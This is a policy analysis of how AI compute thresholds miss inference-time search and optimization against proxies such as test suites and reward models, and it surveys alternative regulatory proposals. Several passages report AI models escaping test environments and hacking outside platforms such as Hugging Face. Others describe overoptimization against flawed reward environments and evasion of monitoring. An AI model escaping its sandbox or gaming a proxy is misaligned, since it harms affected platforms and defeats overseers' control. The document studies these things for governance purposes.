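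The EU threshold is only a rough measure of capability, so this case doesn't count as a failure to measure optimization pressure. If the developer had used all 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, its selection ratio would be 1 and its model would still exceed the threshold.

The two systems also differ in what someone gets by copying the weights, which matters to a regulator. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so copying them also copies the improvement. Anyone who copies the second developer's weights gets the weaker model and has to supply the test suite and 64 times the inference compute to get the improvement from search.

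### Who is responsible for the search

Often someone other than the model's developer builds the search. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover companies that modify another company's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that only builds a search wrapper around a model uses no training compute, so it can't reach that threshold however many outputs its wrapper samples.

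The state laws leave a similar gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on model developers. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. It would have treated a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model. Neither provision would have counted a search at deployment, although compute providers are best placed to notice a very large one.

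### Ord's argument

Toby Ord argued in 2025 that inference at deployment could break governance by training compute altogether. Ord's essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for capability:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. If its users scale up inference by four orders of magnitude, that is equivalent under the rule to 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute. The model would then perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is above every threshold in force.

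The whole service doesn't have to run at that level. A user could multiply inference by 100,000 for only a handful of important tasks, which the rule treats as equivalent to 3.5 orders of magnitude more training compute. The model would look ordinary to almost everyone else who used it. Ord also suggested that OpenAI's deep research, a product based on o3 that searches the web and writes reports, may have outperformed a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP while staying below that threshold itself.

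Ord thinks counting inference compute as well would not fix the threshold. Compute thresholds separate potentially dangerous models from harmless ones. If inference counted, whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on how someone used it, and the same weights could be above it for one customer and below it for another.

Ord says the argument's main limitation is that it depends on how far inference can substitute for training. Many techniques reach a plateau where more inference stops improving results. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. Ord expected developers to push these plateaus back quickly and pointed to o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model keeps improving over that range.

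Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates for repeated sampling give lower results for Ord's example than the 0.7 rule does. When answers are easy to check, six orders of magnitude of extra inference compute replaced three of training compute, so four would replace about two. That would make the model equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP, which matches the American thresholds. When answers are hard to check, extra inference replaced at most one order of magnitude of training compute, which would make the model equivalent to one trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

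Evidence since then is mixed. In Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis, scores levelled off as token counts rose, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget. But in AISI's hacking tests, scores showed no sign of levelling off up to 100 million tokens. Ord's case is therefore strongest for tasks like hacking, where an attempt plainly works or fails. Such tasks are also among lawmakers' main concerns. SB 53, for example, names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as one source of catastrophic risk.

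Sources differ on how strongly inference at deployment affects governance by compute thresholds. Ord's essay uses the word "derail", while the abstract of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, says it could "potentially undermine" such measures. The softer wording is easier to defend on present evidence, because a threshold that misses some models that rely heavily on inference-time search can still cover the largest training runs.

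### Inference during training

Ord treats inference during training as a separate case. A developer can run a model with a large inference budget to write proofs, programs or essays, then keep the best and pretrain the next model on them. This could get around a shortage of good human text and let developers enlarge their pretraining runs again. The resulting models would be trained with more compute, so training-compute thresholds would work about as well as before.

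Repeatedly training a model to predict the choices made by its own search, as in expert iteration, could have larger effects than doing so once. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Two copies of its network played 25,000 games against each other, using a tree search that called the network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. Ord argues that the same loop in a general-purpose model might lead to explosive growth in capability.

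Whether such a model reaches a threshold depends on whether the law counts the search, since nearly all the compute in the loop goes into generating games or candidate answers rather than updating the model. The EU counts the search as part of making the model. In California, it depends on whether the search is treated as reinforcement learning or as generating synthetic data, which the definition leaves out.

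Ord notes that heavy inference at deployment reduces the value of stolen weights, because the thief would still have to pay for the inference. Distilling the search into the weights removes that protection.

### Thresholds as a first filter

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". On this view, crossing it should lead to reports and evaluations, and their results should determine what the developer has to do next. Defenders of thresholds don't claim that training compute measures danger precisely.

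The article defends training-compute thresholds on the grounds that compute corresponds roughly to performance, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders can verify it afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make a similar case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They consider compute the best available initial filter but warn against using it alone to choose safety measures.

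Inference compute does poorly by the same criteria. Nobody knows before training how much inference a model's users will run, and the total across all users mostly reflects the model's popularity.

Calling the threshold a first filter doesn't answer Ord's argument, which concerns dangerous systems that stay below it. The threshold triggers no evaluation of those systems, so nothing corrects the mistake. The filter argument works much better for harmless models that cross the threshold, because the evaluation that follows will show that they are harmless, and only some testing is wasted.

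A training-compute threshold can give regulators warning about smaller models it doesn't cover, because search is available to everyone. If 10,000 times the inference compute makes a small model dangerous, the same search should make a larger model even more capable, provided the larger model still improves with more search. Developers of the largest models already have to test them. If they test with realistic inference budgets, regulators should learn of a new danger before smaller models with more search can reproduce it. If the budgets are too small, regulators may not get this warning.

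Thresholds also become less selective as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator could therefore have hundreds of models to examine and still have no authority over a model trained below the threshold that users run with heavy inference-time search.

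### Frontier models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken under 10^26 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold usually have to rely on such estimates, so they may also be too high.

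The figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training as well as pretraining, according to a Twitter clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because dangerous models might soon need less compute than the agreements assume. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that Anthropic's statement concerned "most" models. The largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26.

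Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", so its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report when releasing it. This exemption covers these Claude models if Anthropic counts compute the way the statute does, which is uncertain for synthetic data. The EU threshold is 10^25, so all of these models could be above it even though their reported compute is "under 10^26".

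The disclosure is consistent with Ord's argument but does not confirm it. A shift of effort from training to inference would produce strong models with modest training compute, but so would better training methods, which Kaplan credits. In Kaplan's account, algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, although compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The disclosure does not include how much inference these models use.

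Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold even without inference-time search. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that algorithmic progress in language models is worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, if training a model took 10^26 operations when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, a developer could match it with about 3.4 × 10^25 in December 2026. Thirty months after the signing, 10^25 would be enough.

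Search at deployment would add to the effect of better algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer train with a third of the compute, and search makes up for another factor of ten on some task, a model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP could match one that used to need 10^26 FLOP on that task. A regulator can respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold from time to time, but no single threshold can account for search, because its effect differs by task and by user.

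### California's review

California published a review of its AI safety laws on November 18, 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, after what the governor's office called dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main recommendations:

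- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Developers would report more kinds of incidents and prepare ways to shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

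None of these recommendations would change the 10^26 threshold. The first would make it less important, because standards for "all AI companies" would also apply to developers below it. Testing during deployment could reveal what a model does with a large inference budget, if the testers use one. The legislature would have to turn most of the recommendations into law.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the AGORA text, it must take into account that developers should be able to tell before training or deployment whether the law will apply, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to verify the result.

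These criteria favour training compute over inference compute, for the reasons that defenders of training compute give. A developer plans a training run in advance and can document it afterwards. It can't predict that a customer will generate 10,000 answers to one question next year, and an outsider can't easily verify that this happened. The department could recommend a lower training threshold without violating any of the criteria, but adding deployed inference to the definition would be much harder to reconcile with them.

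### Revenue tests and duties on the whole company

A company may come under these laws because of one large model and then have duties that affect how it uses all of its models. But revenue above $500 million doesn't bring a company under California's SB 53 unless it has also trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A rich company whose largest model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train has no duties under the act, however much inference it sells.

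A company that has crossed the training-compute threshold with any model is a "frontier developer". If its revenue is also high enough, it must publish a framework that describes its internal governance, its security and how it assesses catastrophic risks, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. If the company also offers a smaller model with heavy inference-time search, the law doesn't require a transparency report for that product. The company may still apply its framework to the smaller model, which is easier because it already has the practices and staff for the larger one.

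The law doesn't count inference toward the threshold that defines a frontier model, but its duties for models above the threshold do extend to inference. A large developer must assess the risks before it deploys a frontier model or uses it extensively inside the company, and must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These duties cover, for example, running thousands of copies of a model on the company's own research.

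The definition of an incident in SB 53 leaves another gap, which a lower compute threshold would not have closed. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The act treats loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had opposed the act, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company later asked the state to strengthen it.

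In the EU, exceeding 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, which its provider can try to rebut. The Commission can also reach a model below that threshold more directly, by designating it. The criteria for designation in the Act's Annex XIII include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users.

The developer that replaced reinforcement learning with best-of-64 could therefore still come under the Act's strictest duties. Its training compute would remain at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the Commission could base its decision on what the model achieves with its search and tools. The Commission would first have to find out about this performance, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify it.

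## Rules that could cover inference

The developer that replaced reinforcement learning with best-of-64 is a useful test case for new rules. Its model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the developer has no duty to notify the European Commission. Yet its product selects as strongly on the test suite as a competitor's that exceeds the EU threshold. Judging a rule for such systems requires asking what it measures, who can check the measurement, how a developer could evade it, and whether the measured value changes with pressure on a proxy or only with compute.

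| Proposal | What it measures | Who can check | Easiest evasion | Does it respond to proxy pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower training thresholds | Training FLOP | Auditors with training records | Leave the improvement to search | No |
| Combined figure | Training FLOP and inference FLOP per task | Nobody in advance | Split a search across accounts | No |
| Capability trigger | Test scores | Evaluators with access to the system | Test with a small budget | Only with an independent judge |
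| Size trigger | Revenue | Financial auditors | Release through a small company | No |
| Monitoring of inference | Requests, tokens, customers | Cloud providers | Use private hardware | Rarely |
| Whole-company accounting | Share of compute by use | Outside auditors | Relabel the work | No |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Prediction error on unseen text | Auditors with a shared set of texts | Move effort to reinforcement learning | No |

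### Lower and tiered training thresholds

Toby Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that developers have post-trained to make heavy use of inference. Auditors could check from training records whether a model exceeds the threshold, but it's hard to know where to set it. To account for users who multiply inference by 10,000, a regulator following Ord's rule of thumb would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to about 1.6 × 10^22. With Villalobos and Atkinson's rates for repeated sampling, it would drop to 10^23 for tasks that are easy to check and 10^24 for tasks that are hard to check. The highest of these thresholds is about 60 times the lowest. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second could finish a run of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in about 11,000 hours, which is within reach of a university department.

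Ord's line also depends on the kind of post-training. Repeated sampling works on any model whose answers vary, and the best-of-64 developer used it without reinforcement learning, so the lower line might not apply to its model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and would require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP. Of these thresholds, the post-training limit comes closest to limiting proxy pressure, because developers optimize against reward models and test suites during post-training. The competitor's 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would be 20 times that limit. But a run can do a lot of damage with far less compute. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, correctness collapsed during a run that sampled only 320 responses.

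Agreements of this kind also assume that dangerous training needs a lot of compute. backslashN recounts that under Plan A, another proposed international slowdown, publishing algorithmic advances was supposed to be safe because all clusters large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If training a frontier model takes less compute, more clusters are large enough to do it, and monitors have to find more of them.

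In the United States, the dispute over thresholds has mostly been about cost. In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks predicted that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation, Sacks objected that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that big laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

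Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP, which weakens the point about distance. Those models used less than ten times the compute of a 10^25 threshold, and a 10^27 threshold would miss them. Sacks's concern about small firms is better founded, since Kumar and Manning expect more than a hundred models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Restricting the duties to large developers, as the revenue tests in California and New York do, would address much of that concern. But it would exempt a small company selling heavy search on a capable model, and neither side's preferred threshold would count that search.

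### A combined figure for training and inference

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' weighted sum of logarithms would count it, but the result depends on the exchange rate. Drawing 64 programs instead of one adds 1.8 orders of magnitude of inference compute. For the best-of-64 product, the equivalent training compute is:

- 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the rate for repeated sampling with easy checking
- 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the rate for hard checking, up to the limit of that trade
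- 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP under Ord's rule
- 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the rate from Hex

With a threshold of 10^26, the product would be below the line at two of these rates and above it at the other two.

Inference per task is also hard to bound in advance. A customer who sends a provider 1,000 requests could be making 1,000 attempts at one problem or one attempt at each of 1,000 problems. The provider can cap the tokens per request, but the customer can send more requests or open more accounts. If the weights are public, the provider can't cap anything.

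A regulator could instead count only the search that a developer builds into its own product, using a maximum that the developer declares. The developer knows this number before release, and an auditor can check it against the code. This rule would cover the best-of-64 wrapper but not any search that customers add.

The capacity of a data centre is also known in advance. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that President Biden's executive order had a trigger for computing facilities as well as for models. The facility trigger applied to data centres with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a centre at that threshold performs 8.6 × 10^24 operations a day, almost as many as the best-of-64 developer used for its whole training run. The trigger applies equally to training and inference. But a centre that serves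 short chatbot answers to millions of people would also exceed it, so capacity shows only where large searches are possible.

A combined figure would not measure proxy pressure either, since a majority vote among 64 answers uses as much inference compute as best-of-64.

### Measured capability and company size

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside tests and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on using AI to build its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to the details quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. The embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, and the government could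 block a release, a training run or an internal deployment.

Capability tests can cover search if evaluators run the system with the same search its users will have. The best-of-64 product would then do as well as its competitor on coding tests, so a trigger based on those tests would treat the two alike. Evaluators with inside access could check that the company had not chosen a small search budget to keep the score down.

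But someone has to decide which models to test, and Caputo notes that the EU's AI Office has limited resources and no clear way to choose among many possible models. Caputo therefore expects the 10^25 line to matter more in practice than a presumption would suggest, since it provides an actual cutoff. If officials use training compute to choose which models to test, a developer that stays below the line can also avoid the test.

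A rule could also select companies by size, measured by revenue, and require large ones to test their strongest systems regardless of training compute. Revenue appears in audited accounts, and companies with high revenue can usually afford large searches. The rule would miss small companies and people who run open-weight models, and revenue doesn't measure how strongly a company has optimized against a proxy.

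Amodei's speed limit is also based on capability. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, generously assuming that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If it applied only to large jumps, a company could avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements.

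Search creates a further gap, because the waiting period applies to models. Suppose a company clears a model for use in its own research and then runs it with ten times as much search. Its researchers now have a stronger system, but the rule doesn't delay their use of it because the model isn't new. To close this gap, the rule would have to compare whole systems, each at the search budget the company's researchers use.

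Overoptimization could also push a product over a capability trigger if the regulator's test shares flaws with the test suite used in the search. The extra scrutiny might be welcome, but only a judge that the company has not used for training or search would reveal that the programs had got worse.

### Monitoring inference where it runs

Caputo also proposes monitoring inputs such as data, inference compute and algorithmic innovation. Cloud providers could do much of the reporting on inference compute, since they already record what their customers use. *Beyond Training* describes two earlier proposals to give them a regulatory role. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make compute providers verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Heim and colleagues later argued that providers could also secure systems, keep records,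 verify claims and enforce rules.

These ideas suit training better than inference. Pretraining the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model would occupy 10,000 chips for 26 days if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A search with 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which one such chip could finish in 21 hours. The provider can't recognize this search by its size, because thousands of ordinary customers use as much compute.

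*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari, divides twenty mechanisms for governing inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ansari rates fifteen of them "currently deployable", which means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, though the mechanism may still be too incomplete or unreliable to enforce a law. The ratings draw on evidence from four vendors. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it.

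Ansari then classifies those who might try to defeat these mechanisms by three levels of capability and four roles: developer, deployer, end user, or someone who fine-tunes the model or builds a scaffold for it. The readiness ratings hold only against a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium capability. Ansari rates no mechanism adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer.

The weaknesses differ by role. A deployer can lie about which model it is running or tamper with the attestation, the technical evidence meant to prove which one it is. A user can spread a large search over many false identities. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, although controls on the provider's platform may survive. Platform controls also stop working when someone downloads the weights and runs them on private hardware.

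Monitoring could therefore give a regulator a fair picture of ordinary commercial use, but not of searches that a government hides. It also intrudes more on privacy than oversight of training does, because individual queries can reveal what a person is working on.

Even complete records of inference may not show proxy pressure. For the best-of-64 product, a cloud provider might record 64 similar requests while the tests that choose the winner run on another company's computers. If a reward model on the provider's platform does the scoring instead, its requests would appear next to the others, and an auditor could infer that a search had taken place. Ansari's mechanisms include monitoring a model's written reasoning, which might expose a plan to exploit a test. This monitoring would not expose selection by a separate program, because the model can generate its answers without any information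 about that program.

### Accounting for a whole company's compute

Instead of setting a threshold for each model, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company account for all the compute it uses. The company would log the chip-hours of every workload, sort the workloads by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. The company would then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. The proposal illustrates this with two allocations:

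| Use of compute | Without pacing | With reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with outputs that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In a shorter post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

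This accounting covers kinds of inference that training thresholds may miss. Dean and Larsen define internal inference to include evaluations, the company's own coding agents and the outputs that models generate during reinforcement learning. They divide it by purpose, so inference counts toward the cap if it supports capabilities work or generates or filters training data. The log also records whether outputs feed into training. If a company runs a search for customers and later trains on the winning answers, the search counts as capabilities compute. Under the EU AI Act, the company could argue that the search compute doesn't count.

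The definition of capabilities work is the weak point. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements: limiting these activities must substantially slow AI progress, the limit must still work when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and experts must mostly agree on how to classify each case. Counting everything a company does as capabilities work would meet all three but leave no room for safety research or serving customers. They accept a narrower definition, and would rather it count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

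To discourage relabelling, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute outside that category were mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. At 2%, it would do so only 45% of the time. Even when the sample did include one, a misleading description could fool the reader. Companies could also move work to outside compute that the log doesn't cover. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under strong adversarial pressure. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

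Some of this information is already becoming public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and measures how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from within the company.

Reallocation could increase the pressure from search. The best-of-64 wrapper counts as serving customers, which grows from 19% to 51% of compute in the example. If demand stayed the same, a company that had enough compute for 24 draws per request before the change would have enough for 64 afterwards. By the best-of-n formula, this adds about 1 nat of selection. A cap might also reduce the pressure from training, because reinforcement learning would have to compete with other research for a smaller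 share. The accounts would show neither change. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a rule about the pace of progress, but those activities can include strong selection on a flawed proxy.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Compute figures also leave out improvements in training methods, so two researchers can use the same FLOP and get very different models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes comparing developers by how well their pretrained models predict text. The measure is pretraining loss, the average of −ln p over a set of unseen text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and lower values of either mean better predictions.

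overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

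A METR staff member quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute, because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Comparing loss between companies is harder, since it depends on the text and on how each model splits that text into tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

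The measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI reports that written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, and search around the model can't reduce it either. The best-of-64 product and its competitor start from equally good pretrained checkpoints, so a loss limit would treat both the same as the checkpoint alone. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, a period in which post-training and reasoning brought large gains.

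Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to limits based on it. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the figures behind the argument. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

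Kaplan's second objection is that developers could, with almost no effort, make the loss look worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that can never write the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite, though it could still be very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a change of training objective or tokenizer could have a similar effect while serving a legitimate purpose. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to reveal abilities the company has hidden.

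The third objection bears most directly on optimization pressure. If a rule limits only pretraining, companies have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of behaviour that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The scorer in such an environment is a proxy. A limit on loss could thus increase optimization against proxies by encouraging developers to shift effort to reinforcement learning, just as a training threshold can encourage them to use search.

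*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a further concern from Anthropic that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. If a company discovers improvements but can't use them, capability may jump when the limit ends or someone breaks it. Larsen and colleagues also think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

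They still support the proposal, because some delay is better than none and developers could add other limits later. That is a reasonable case for slowing AI development, but it does not make loss a measure of proxy pressure. Kaplan suggests tracking loss alongside the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. The capability measure would reflect reinforcement learning, and also search if the tests included it.

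### Disclosing optimization pressure

None of these proposals asks a developer what it has optimized against, or how strongly. The measurements from earlier sections suggest a disclosure that would. For each major product, the developer would report:

1. The proxies it used in training, such as reward models, test suites and AI judges, with the approximate share of reinforcement learning that used each.
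2. The proxies that select outputs in the deployed product.
3. Whether any of these are the same, or share training data, annotators or a parent model.
4. The search budget per request, including draws, retries and beam width, both in typical use and at the maximum.
5. The selection ratio of the final outputs for each proxy, counted from the last checkpoint before any optimization against a scorer. If the ratio is too large to measure, the developer would give a lower limit.
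6. Scores from a held-out judge for single draws, for the deployed budget and for at least one larger budget, with margins of error.

The table below applies this to three versions of the coding product under two assumptions. The first is that, after reinforcement learning, a single program has the same distribution of scores, not just the same average, as the best of 64 from the pretrained checkpoint. The second is that the true score follows the earlier curve that peaks at 100 draws.

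| Reported item | Search only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training proxy | None | Test suite | Test suite |
| Search proxy | Test suite | None | Same test suite |
| Draws per request | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Selection ratio | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| True gain, as a share of the peak | 99.6% | 99.6% | 82% |

The version that combines training and search has the same search budget as the search-only version and the same training as the training-only version, so the problem is visible only in the selection ratio and the held-out scores. Based on these, the remedy is to reduce the number of draws or select with a different proxy.

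These measurements would take little compute. Drawing 10,000 programs of 10,000 tokens for each of 200 prompts takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the pretraining compute. Human judgement is more expensive. Comparing answers from three search budgets with single answers, 400 times per budget, takes 300 hours if an expert needs 15 minutes per comparison. The developer would have to repeat some of this work after every substantial change to the weights or the scorer. A company with thousands of training environments couldn't describe each one usefully, so it might group them by type and let an auditor inspect a random sample.

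If the developer published everything, competitors could copy its reward model, and attackers could look for outputs that exploit it. The developer could instead publish a summary and show the details only to an auditor or to embedded evaluators. Dean and Larsen suggest putting their compute figures in the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and eventually in a document that carries real legal liability, such as a financial disclosure. Those documents would also suit this disclosure.

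Developers could game this rule by choosing a favorable base policy. If the developer of the version with both training and search used the trained checkpoint as its base, the reported ratio would fall from 4,096 to 64, so the rule has to fix the base policy. Some developers don't have access to the base policy. A developer that trained on another company's outputs can name the model that produced them, but usually can't measure how much selection went into them. Developers could also present a search as part of the model's reasoning, or report results on easy prompts where every version does well. An auditor would therefore need access to the code and should choose the prompts.

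Developers also have an incentive to optimize against the held-out judge. If a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints and reports the best score, the judge's random errors alone will raise that score by about 1.9 standard errors on average. An outside party should control the judge, limit how often the developer can use it, and regularly replace some of its prompts. When even experts can't tell which answer is better, the developer should report the selection ratio and say that it doesn't know whether optimization has passed the point where output quality peaks.

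The count would still leave out selection by customers, because a developer can't report how many times people resample until an answer passes their own tests. But the developer can publish held-out results at inference budgets well above its default, which would give those customers some warning of where further selection starts to make the answers worse.
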